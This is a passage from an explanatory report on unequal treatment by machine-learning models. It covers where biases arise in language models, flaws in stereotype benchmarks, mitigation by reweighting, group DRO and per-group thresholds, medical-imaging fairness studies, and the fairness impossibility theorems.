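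The more useful test depends on the decision it will inform. A developer choosing pre-training data needs to know what biases the model has learned, and can measure them by scoring sentence pairs, even on a base model that cannot yet follow instructions. A company that uses a model to write job advertisements or school materials should test the text the model produces.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

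In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used experiments to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a medical treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Only a few of the 32 biases they studied, including stereotyping, concern social groups, so the results are only indirectly relevant to unequal treatment.

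The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. Each model was therefore also trained on the data originally used with the other. Each fine-tuned model received 32 bias scores. If the fine-tuning data determined the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores, even when they came from different pre-trained models.

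The table shows the average distance between the models' sets of scores.

| How the models were grouped | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pre-trained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. The team found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. The groups were not sharply separated, since models with different pre-training were only about 12% further apart than models that shared it. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pre-training" here includes more than the data. The team fine-tuned its own models by training a small set of added parameters instead of adjusting all the existing ones, which may have limited how much fine-tuning could change.

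In one test, pre-training apparently determined the direction of a bias that appeared only after fine-tuning. The test measured whether a believable conclusion makes a model more likely to accept an argument, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models still scored above it. A developer who tested only the base model would therefore have found nothing to correct.

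### Does bias survive prompting and fine-tuning?

Many users adapt a model by writing a prompt, without training it. In the Apple study *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias carries over from a model to its prompted use. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model linked it to "he" than to "she". They measured this once from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, and again after prompting it with a multiple-choice question.

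In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the results before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Occupations that leaned male before prompting still leaned male afterwards. The size of the lean, which a correlation doesn't measure, often fell. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between "he" and "she" dropped from 22% to 10% with a simple prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the bias fell only in sentences with a clear right answer, not in those where the pronoun could refer to either person.

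The team also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. The most successful existing method cut the average difference in Llama 3 8B from about 27% to 6%, but in Mistral and Falcon the biases before and after prompting still correlated above 0.9. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend making the pre-trained model fairer, but note that their correlations do not establish cause.

Earlier research on fine-tuned models had pointed the other way. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether stereotypes learned in pre-training lead to harmful behaviour after a model is fine-tuned for a task. They found that reducing bias in the pre-trained model might not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data was more promising. They still thought pre-training mattered, since they also found that simply changing how often words appeared together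 in the fine-tuning data had little effect on a pre-trained model. By contrast, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had found that removing bias before fine-tuning could make the final model fairer.

The conflict comes partly from differences in method. Prompting leaves every parameter unchanged, so the model's associations would probably remain, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters and supplies new labels. Most of the earlier studies also used much smaller models built to fill in missing words, and they measured bias with unrelated tests before and after adaptation, while Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure both times.

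The studies also answer different questions. Apple's team found that biases before and after prompting are correlated, while Steed's team changed the pre-trained model and checked whether bias later decreased. A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that such a change will work. For a company that fine-tunes a model on its own hiring records, the labels in those records could matter more than the stereotypes in the original model. A company that only writes prompts has no new labels to override those stereotypes.

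### Faults in the stereotype benchmarks

CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and WinoBias supplied most of these measurements, and all three have known problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined them and a fourth benchmark, Winogender, and catalogued pitfalls that threaten the benchmarks' validity as measures of stereotyping. Yahia and colleagues used a later version of CrowS-Pairs in which other researchers had revised some sentences, but that version still has problems.

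In the pair about learning new tricks, for example, a model might prefer the sentence about old people because it resembles the proverb about old dogs, regardless of what associations it has learned about age. One StereoSet item compares "The chess player was Asian" with "The chess player was Hispanic". A preference for the first could reflect a stereotype, the frequency of the two words or the actual nationalities of famous players. It is also unclear what an unbiased model should do.

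The untrained models' scores also show that 50% is not a reliable neutral point. These models had read nothing and could not hold any stereotypes, yet OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion, and an untrained Pythia model in only 27%. Something about the sentences must favour the reversed version, perhaps how the software divides words into pieces. During training, OLMo's score on religion more than doubled to 44%, a larger change than for gender, where the finished model looks far more biased. Yet a score of 44% would usually be read as slight opposition to religious stereotypes.

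The patching experiment is another reason for caution, because OLMo kept about 60% of its preference for gender stereotypes and roughly half of its preference for racial ones when noise obscured the word for the group. The noise may not have hidden the word completely. The model may also have assigned the stereotyped word a higher probability in that sentence whichever group the sentence was about.

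Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems but add others. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. The smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick a particular letter regardless of the question. Because the benchmark spreads stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, a model that always answers "B" gets a bias score near zero. Someone who compared only these scores could mistake a model that can't do the test for an unbiased one.

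### Small models and large ones

Yahia and colleagues lacked the hardware for models above 13 billion parameters, and the detailed work on recipes and internal states used models of one or two billion. Gadhia and colleagues tested only a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest commercial models are many times bigger, and their developers put far more work into post-training, often explicitly to prevent offensive or discriminatory answers. The finding that OLMo's post-training did not change its stereotypes may be weak evidence about post-training of that kind.

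In Apple's study, Llama 3 70B was less biased than Llama 3 8B both before and after prompting, and the models that did better on a test of reasoning tended to respond better to debiasing prompts. When the prompt asserted the opposite stereotypes, the 70B model largely reversed its biases. A more capable model may therefore be easier to correct after pre-training, even if it learned the same associations. But four models from three families are too few to establish a trend, and other comparisons have found that gaps between groups sometimes grow with scale.

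The early rise in stereotype scores is more likely to hold for larger models, because it appeared at every size from 1 to 13 billion parameters and any language model has to learn which words go together. Outsiders can't yet check in the same way whether later training can undo it in the largest models, because they would need checkpoints from before and after post-training, which commercial developers seldom release.

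## Mitigation during training and at deployment, compared with changing the data

Collecting new data is slow and expensive, and balancing existing data often closes only part of a gap. A developer can instead keep the data and change how the model learns from it. An organisation that buys a finished model can change how it turns the model's scores into decisions.

### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. The developer calculates a weight for each example before training, and the program multiplies that example's loss by its weight. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, describe a standard formula that Kamiran and Calders devised:

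weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight is how often a combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often it actually occurs. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1.

Suppose an employer's records cover 60 male and 40 female applicants, and the employer hired 40 of the men and 10 of the women. Half of the applicants got a job, so hired women would make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the records if sex made no difference. They make up only 0.1, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.

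| | People | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |

In the weighted data, half the men and half the women got the job, so sex on its own no longer helps to predict who did. Women still account for only 40% of the total weight, so a developer who wants both groups to have equal influence needs different weights, such as the ninefold weight on group B in the 900/100 example.

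The formula does not account for whether the employer's decisions were right. If the employer turned down qualified women, reweighting doubles the influence of the ten it hired but still trains the model to treat the other 30 as unsuitable.

### Training for the worst-off group

Kamiran and Calders's weights stay fixed throughout training. Worst-group training, which researchers call group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, changes the weights as it goes. The developer first sorts the examples into groups, such as blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. The program measures each group's average loss, gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses, updates the parameters and repeats. It is looking for the parameters that minimise

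max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and the sum runs over those examples. Because each group's loss is an average, a group of 1,000 photographs matters as much as a group of 70,000. Sagawa and colleagues used this method to improve accuracy on the rarest group in the hair-colour experiment.

Any weighting method can stop working in a large network. Once the network fits every training example, each loss is close to zero, so giving an example more weight has little effect. Developers therefore have to limit how closely the network fits the training data, for instance by stopping training early or penalising large parameters.

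### Retraining the last layer and editing representations

The earlier layers of a deep network turn an image or text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer computes the answer from that list. Sometimes the representation contains the information needed to answer correctly for a rare group, but the last layer relies on an easier cue. Last-layer retraining keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set of examples balanced across groups.

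Retraining only the last layer takes little compute because that layer is small. ResNet-50, a common network for classifying photographs, has more than 20 million parameters, and only about 4,000 of them are in the last layer when there are two possible answers. The method cannot help if the earlier layers never learned the relevant features, which is more likely when a group hardly appeared in the original data.

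Representation editing changes the list of numbers itself. The developer compares the representations of two groups and finds the direction v, a list of numbers with length one, along which they differ most. For each new input with representation h, the program then removes the part that lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, suppose a network represents each X-ray by two numbers, and only the first differs between men and women. The X-rays of a man and a woman with the same disease have representations (3, 5) and (−1, 5). With v = (1, 0), the program subtracts (3, 0) from the man's and (−1, 0) from the woman's. This leaves (0, 5) for both, so the last layer gives both the same output.

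A real network usually spreads information about sex over hundreds of numbers, and some of it can remain in combinations of those numbers after the edit removes one direction. The edit can also remove useful information, because features that differ between men and women may be signs of disease. A related method, adversarial training, removes the information during training. A second network learns to predict each person's group from the representation, and the main network's loss rises when those predictions are accurate.

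### A separate threshold for each group

A user who cannot alter the network can still choose different thresholds for different groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out two standards for doing so. Here Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the decision and A is the person's group:

- equal opportunity: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) is the same for every value of A
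- equalised odds: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) and Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) are both the same for every value of A

In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalised odds also requires this for people who would default. The next table shows a hypothetical lender that starts with a threshold of 0.8 for everyone, then lowers it for group B.

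| | Reliable borrowers approved | Would-be defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.8 | 90% | 20% |
| Group B, threshold 0.8 | 50% | 5% |
| Group B, threshold 0.65 | 90% | 35% |

The lower threshold achieves equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because the lender now approves 35% of B's would-be defaulters and 20% of A's. The model's scores separate good and bad risks less well in group B, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. To achieve equalised odds without refusing more of B's reliable borrowers, the lender would have to make worse decisions about A. It could ignore the scores of about 21% of A's applicants and approve nine in ten of them at random. Hardt and colleagues allow for such random decisions. In practice, a lender could instead accept a small difference between the groups.

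The lender needs records of the true outcomes for each group to set the thresholds, and must know each applicant's group to apply them. It does not need the training data or access to the model's internals. Lenders often lack the full record, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Face recognition systems usually have no record of the person's group. The law may also forbid different thresholds by race or sex.

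### Simple balancing against worst-group training

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these training methods with simpler ones on four standard tasks: recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, telling land birds from water birds on misleading backgrounds, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and spotting toxic online comments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and task, and ran each combination five times.

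The table gives accuracy on the group where the model did worst. "Reweighted" means the program drew examples from every group equally often, and "subsampled" means the team discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Subsampled | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Birds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
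| Sentence pairs | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Toxic comments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

The smallest hair-colour group has 1,387 photographs, so subsampling kept only 5,548 of the 162,770, about 3%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose by six points. Idrissi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the advice to "just collect more data", at least when the new data has the same mixture. They also acknowledge that the tasks may be too easy. Their networks were pretrained on large general collections, which probably reduced the number of examples they needed.

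Group DRO leads only because of its results on the sentence-pair task. On the other three tasks, subsampling averages 82.2% and the other two remedies 81.3%. In the sentence-pair task, the misleading cue is a word such as "no" or "never", which appears in only a small share of the pairs. Subsampling discards much useful data to correct this mild problem, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights more gently.

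How the team chose the final model mattered more than which method they used. For the results in the table, they picked the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they picked by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the four methods, more than the seven-point gap between the best and worst averages. This probably helps explain why ordinary training reached 79.7% on hair colour here but only 41.1% in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. To choose by worst-group accuracy, a developer needs to know the group of each person in the validation set.

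The study also confirms that reweighting depends on limiting how closely the network fits the training data. When this limit was weaker, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling removes the majority's extra examples, so its effect does not depend on how close the fit is.

### Thresholds against other methods, on tables of data

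Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more elaborate methods are better than group thresholds. They argue that earlier comparisons had two faults. Researchers often required the thresholds to equalise error rates exactly but allowed their own method a small gap, and allowing a gap makes high accuracy easier to reach. The methods being compared also started from different underlying models, so a new method could score higher just because its model made better predictions.

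To correct the first fault, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. To correct the second, they reversed the usual procedure by taking each model trained to be fair and setting its group thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They call this unprocessing.

Their main experiments used US census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment, with four racial groups and between 0.6 and 2.3 million people per task. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method (or none). They then took the single most accurate model after unprocessing and applied group thresholds to it. At every permitted gap, on every task, the adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models within the margin of error. In total they trained 11,000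 models on six datasets, with the same outcome.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had used a fairness method, which had apparently helped to produce better scores. But it was the thresholds that closed the gap, and they took far less computing. One of the better training-stage methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

This is strong evidence for thresholds on tables of data, where each person is a row of facts such as age and occupation. It is much weaker evidence for deep learning, because the winning models were all built from decision trees and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. The mathematics behind their result also assumes that the model's scores are already close to the best possible predictions, in which case, as Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016, thresholds are close to the best possible correction. A model trained on a million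 census records may meet that condition, but a skin-cancer network trained on hardly any images of dark skin does not. Better training could improve that network's scores, which no threshold can do.

In 2025, Saini and colleagues compared ways of choosing weights, also using tabular data. They trained random forests, another method built from decision trees, on 11 datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. They weighted the examples equally, with the Kamiran and Calders formula, or with weights found by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm started with 20 random sets of weights, kept those that gave the best mix of accuracy and fairness, combined and altered them, and repeated this for 50 generations.

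The formula's weights were not significantly better overall than equal weights. The evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the aim was accuracy together with equal rates of favourable decisions, but on only 2 when the aim was accuracy together with equal false negative rates.

The scoring favoured the search to some extent. Methods scored higher for offering a wide range of compromises between accuracy and fairness, and 1,000 different sets of weights will offer a wider range than one set run 1,000 times. The team also warns that a model can equalise the rate of favourable decisions by treating every group worse. The search needs thousands of training runs, which is practical for a small random forest but not for a large neural network.

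### Medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained more than 7,000 deep networks on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. They compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, among them resampling, group DRO and several forms of adversarial training. Their main measure was the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They calculated this for all patients and for the worst-off group, and measured the gap between groups.

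None of the ten alternatives was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three. They could still help in some cases. The team ranked the methods across all the collections, so a method that works well on only a few would not stand out. Some collections were also tiny, with 110 scans in the smallest. SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over many training steps and ignores group membership, ranked first for the worst-off group, but its lead could have been due to chance.

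Zong and colleagues suggest that each method targets one cause of bias, whereas real datasets have several. For instance, resampling corrects for small groups but not for wrong labels. This may be why balancing worked best for Idrissi and colleagues on tasks where one misleading cue ran through most of the data. In both studies, the choice of final model affected the results. Zong and colleagues found that choosing the model by the worst-off group's results significantly improved that group's results without significantly reducing overall performance.

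Fairness methods can also level down, which means making groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off. Zong and colleagues cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that these methods typically narrow gaps this way in large vision networks, and that some versions harm both groups. Conversely, SWAD sometimes improved every group's results while widening the gap between groups. Zong and colleagues propose judging a diagnostic system by its results for the worst-off group, because diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from another. They would give the gap more weight when a system allocates something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

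### When a fair model moves to another hospital

Two years later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported more favourable results for some of the same methods on chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on images from a Boston hospital, covering four findings, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the network missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close that gap with little loss of overall performance.

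The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. MEDFAIR measured how well a network ranks patients within each group, which does not depend on any threshold. Yang and colleagues measured missed disease using one threshold for all patients. A network can rank patients equally well within the young and old groups and still miss more disease in the young if it gives all young patients lower scores. Using a separate threshold for each group might have closed part of that gap without retraining.

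The team then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that performed better overall in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient group, the networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In 3 more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. The correlation was strongest, at 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and the patient's age. A hospital therefore could not assume that fairness would carry over to its own patients, or that it would not.

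A network trained in California wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate on California X-rays. When the same network was used on the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The new images were harder for the network to classify correctly, especially those of women.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network that would stay fair at new hospitals. They froze each network's earlier layers and trained a new last layer to predict the patient's age, race or sex, which measured how much of this information the representation held. Networks that held less of it had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes such information, also gave the smallest gaps at new hospitals. But the team cautions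 against removing it where it is medically relevant, as a patient's sex is in breast cancer. Networks with smaller gaps in Boston also often had scores that matched the true disease rates less evenly across groups.

### What developers use

There is little evidence about which methods are used in practice. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that used any of 13 free software libraries for detecting or reducing bias. They checked 1,885 candidates and found 204 that actually used one. Training-stage methods were the most common, particularly those that add a fairness requirement to the training objective. Hashky and Ragan's review of published methods suggests that researchers have the same preference.

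The results make that choice hard to justify on tabular data, where thresholds did so well. Cruz and Hardt point out that popular libraries lacked an efficient way to set thresholds that leave a small gap, which may be one practical reason for the choice. Without this feature, thresholds can look needlessly inaccurate.

Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts in which people reported problems with these libraries or asked for help. Developers had trouble deciding what fairness meant for their project, choosing a method and checking whether it had worked. Many of the 204 projects were learning exercises, and companies rarely publish the code of their products, so the findings may not represent commercial systems well. In the public incidents, companies mostly corrected finished products. For example, OpenAI added hidden words to users' prompts, and Google blocked a label.

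### Which skews each stage can reach

| | Changing the data | Changing the training | Changing the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation skew | Can add people who are missing | Can make a few examples count for more, but adds no information | Can even out errors or refer doubtful cases to a person, but cannot improve the scores |
| Historical skew | Can resample or rewrite, but may miss cues that nobody labelled | Can weaken the link between group and answer | Can alter outputs, if the system recognises when it should |
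| Label skew | Can measure the right thing | Can do little without better labels | Can do little with thresholds set on the same labels, though a reviewer may catch mistakes |

Label skew is the hardest for later stages to correct because it also hides the problem. If a model reproduces biased assessors' scores exactly, there is no error for worst-group training to reduce, and the model already satisfies equal opportunity when measured against those scores, so there is no apparent reason to adjust a threshold. Yet the model still underrates the women whom the assessors underrated. In the healthcare costs case, the correction was to choose a different label.

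Worst-group training could make label skew worse when models are imperfect. If a group's labels contain many random mistakes, its loss will stay high, so the method will keep raising that group's weight. A flexible network may then memorise the mistakes.

### The case for correcting the data

The argument for correcting the data first is that skew in the data causes the unequal treatment, that developers can remove it, and that everyone who later uses the data or the model will benefit. A company that corrects only its own product has to repeat the work for its next product, and its customers may unknowingly undo the correction.

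In some settings, such as X-ray collections with very few women, retraining experiments support the claim that skewed data causes the gap between groups. In others, such as faces and photographs of cooking, training on equal numbers from each group left most of the gap. Removing a measured skew therefore does not always remove the cause.

The claim that developers can remove the skew is even weaker for stereotyped output. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rates found in US labour statistics. Matching the training pictures to those rates is not enough, because models can amplify or otherwise change the proportions they learn. They add that no current training method reliably produces the chosen result. A developer can train a model on a particular mixture and measure its output, but each attempt is very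 expensive for a large model.

Later users inherit a correction's mistakes as well as its benefits. They would have inherited the effect of the filters that made OpenAI's pictures of chief executives almost all male, for example. They also inherit the correction's standard of balance. A dataset cannot be balanced both for a maker of children's books who wants half the engineers in its pictures to be women and for a historian who wants the true proportion for 1950.

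### The case for correcting the training

Training-stage methods suit a developer who cannot get more data, for example because a disease is rare or a hospital will not share its records. Changing the training objective should help if the existing examples contain enough information about the small group and the model performs poorly on that group because it was trained to minimise average loss. The hair-colour experiments support this, since the training data already included photographs of blond men.

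But subsampling did almost as well with the same photographs, and it is a data-stage method because it changes what goes into training. So a shortage of data is not enough reason to favour a new objective over a smaller, balanced dataset. Training-stage methods have a clearer advantage where discarding examples would lose too much data, as in the sentence task.

Most of the methods described as needing "no new data" still need to know each person's group, which is often not recorded. Many medical collections, for example, do not record race. Some methods train without group labels but still need them to choose the final model. One of these trains a model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. On average, it gained less than a point over ordinary training in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

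### The case for correcting at deployment

A developer may not know who will use a model or for what. Face recognition, for example, needs a different threshold for unlocking a phone than for searching for a suspect. The organisation that deploys the system knows its purpose, can find out who is affected, and can often change a threshold in an afternoon. The hospital study also supports this argument, because the gap found in Boston did not appear in the Californian data and only a test on local patients could have revealed it.

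Hardt and colleagues also argue that a rule applied at deployment can give a lender an incentive to correct its data. When a model predicts badly for one group, a single threshold usually harms members of that group, for example through refused loans. If the lender must give reliable borrowers in every group the same chance of a loan, it has to accept more bad loans in the group for which its predictions are worst. The lender then bears the losses from poor predictions and can reduce those losses by collecting better data.

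An organisation that knows how a system will be used may still choose badly. British police chiefs knew how their forces used face search, but they reversed a fairer threshold after a month because it produced fewer leads. The argument about incentives holds only if someone can make the organisation keep to the standard.

Bias is also harder to correct in small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that measurements become very noisy when auditors divide people by several characteristics at once. If a hospital's system missed disease in 8 of 40 ill Black women over 65, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 32%. A threshold tuned to those 40 patients could easily make the next 40 worse off. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and indicate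 when there is too little data to decide. Perhaps only the developer, or several hospitals together, would have enough patients to estimate the rate more precisely.

### The argument against repairs after training

Biderman and colleagues make the most general case against leaving corrections until the end. They compare this habit to film crews planning to "fix it in post", after filming is over. They say researchers who see a finished model misbehave ask how to suppress the behaviour but seldom ask why the model learned it. Such a repair leaves the cause in place, as OpenAI's hidden prompt words did, and tends to fail when circumstances change. Because nobody has learned what caused the fault, the next model is likely to have it too. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study training as it happens, so that they can eventually predict a bias, step in while it is forming, and design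 training that avoids it.

Their evidence that repairs fail comes mainly from safety training, which teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Refusals can weaken after further training on harmless examples, or when a request is put in the past tense or in a language with little training data. It is reasonable to expect corrections for bias to have similar weaknesses, but refusing a request and treating two groups equally are different behaviours. The studies of language-model checkpoints are more relevant, since they found that stereotypes form early and that some later training hardly changed them, but those models had not had post-training aimed at stereotypes.

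The strongest reply is that the alternative does not exist yet. Biderman and colleagues themselves say that nobody knows what training data would produce a given rate of women in pictures of a profession. A hospital that finds its system misses more disease in women cannot wait for a theory of training, but it can lower the threshold, have a radiologist check the doubtful cases, or stop using the system. Biderman and colleagues call short-term mitigations "often necessary" and say that a science of training would add to such safeguards without replacing them. Their disagreement with people who rely on such mitigations is therefore mostly about what researchers should work on.

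The comparisons also suggest that late repairs are not always inferior. On tabular data, separate decision thresholds for each group worked as well as any earlier correction. Early corrections can also be fragile, since those that failed to carry over from Boston to other hospitals were made during training. Knowing why a model learned a bias would make it easier to predict when a correction will hold, but a hospital would still not know in advance how its own patients and X-ray machines differ from those in the training data.

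## What fairness theorems rule out

Every mitigation method needs a target, such as equal rates of missed disease or an equal chance of a loan. Some reasonable targets conflict with each other, sometimes even when everyone is represented in the training data and every label is correct.

### Three standards of equal treatment

Most of the debate about yes-or-no predictions concerns three standards:

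- Equal selection rates: the same share of every group gets a yes. Researchers call this demographic parity or statistical parity.
- Equal error rates: the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in every group. This is equalised odds, one of the standards for setting group thresholds.
- Equal reliability of a positive prediction: among the people who get a yes, the same share is truly positive in every group. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV).

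Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected these rates in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are a group's false positive and false negative rates, and p is its base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome being predicted. The equation follows from counting. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false positives for each true positive, gives the share of the group that are false positives. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group that is truly negative, gives the FPR.

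Suppose a hospital uses a network to refer people for further tests, and its PPV is 0.8 and its FNR is 0.2 in both groups. The table shows 1,000 people from each group.

| | Group A, base rate 0.5 | Group B, base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people referred | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy people referred | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of the group referred | 50% | 20% |

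Referrals are equally reliable in both groups, and the network misses the same share of ill people in each, but a healthy member of A is four times as likely as a healthy member of B to face unnecessary tests. Raising B's false positive rate to 20% would mean referring 160 of its healthy people, so half of B's referrals would be wrong, compared with a fifth of A's. If the network referred half of each group, at least 300 of B's 500 referrals would be wrong, because B has only 200 ill people.

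Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score (not a deep network) that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. Other researchers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. By these figures, about 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a high-risk rating went on to reoffend. Because the rating was about equally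 reliable for both groups but their base rates differed, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

The harm depends on what a court does with the rating. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 2.6 months longer than white defendants. If the rating instead gives people access to a support programme, the same gap may benefit Black defendants. Chouldechova therefore describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

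### The impossibility theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
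- Balance for the negative class: people who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of the true negatives and y that of the true positives. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

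x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every positive then scores 1 and every negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction. This holds whether a network or a judge assigns the scores.

Better data can reduce the conflict by making predictions more accurate. If the hospital's network reached a PPV of 0.98 and an FNR of 0.02, the false positive rates would be 2% for A and 0.5% for B, a gap of 1.5 percentage points instead of 15. But accuracy does not equalise selection rates, since a perfect network would still refer 50% of A and 20% of B. Few people would object to that in a hospital, but many would if the system chose job applicants and the base rates differed because one group had worse schools.

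### Meeting the standards approximately

Few organisations need error rates to match exactly, and allowing small gaps can make it possible to come close to meeting fairness criteria that cannot all be met exactly. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. If the positive predictive value is 82% in the first group and 78% in the second, the false positive rates are 17.6% and 15.0%, so the groups differ by at most four points on any of the three measures.

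To measure the effect of such tolerances, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's equation in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations when the rates had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

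The team also searched real datasets for sets of people that a system could select while keeping the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value close to equal across demographic groups, assuming that 30% of the selections were wrong.

| Prediction and groups | Base rates | Share of people a system could select |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, four racial groups | 42% to 50% | Any |
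| Ukrainian mathematics exam, rural and urban pupils | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
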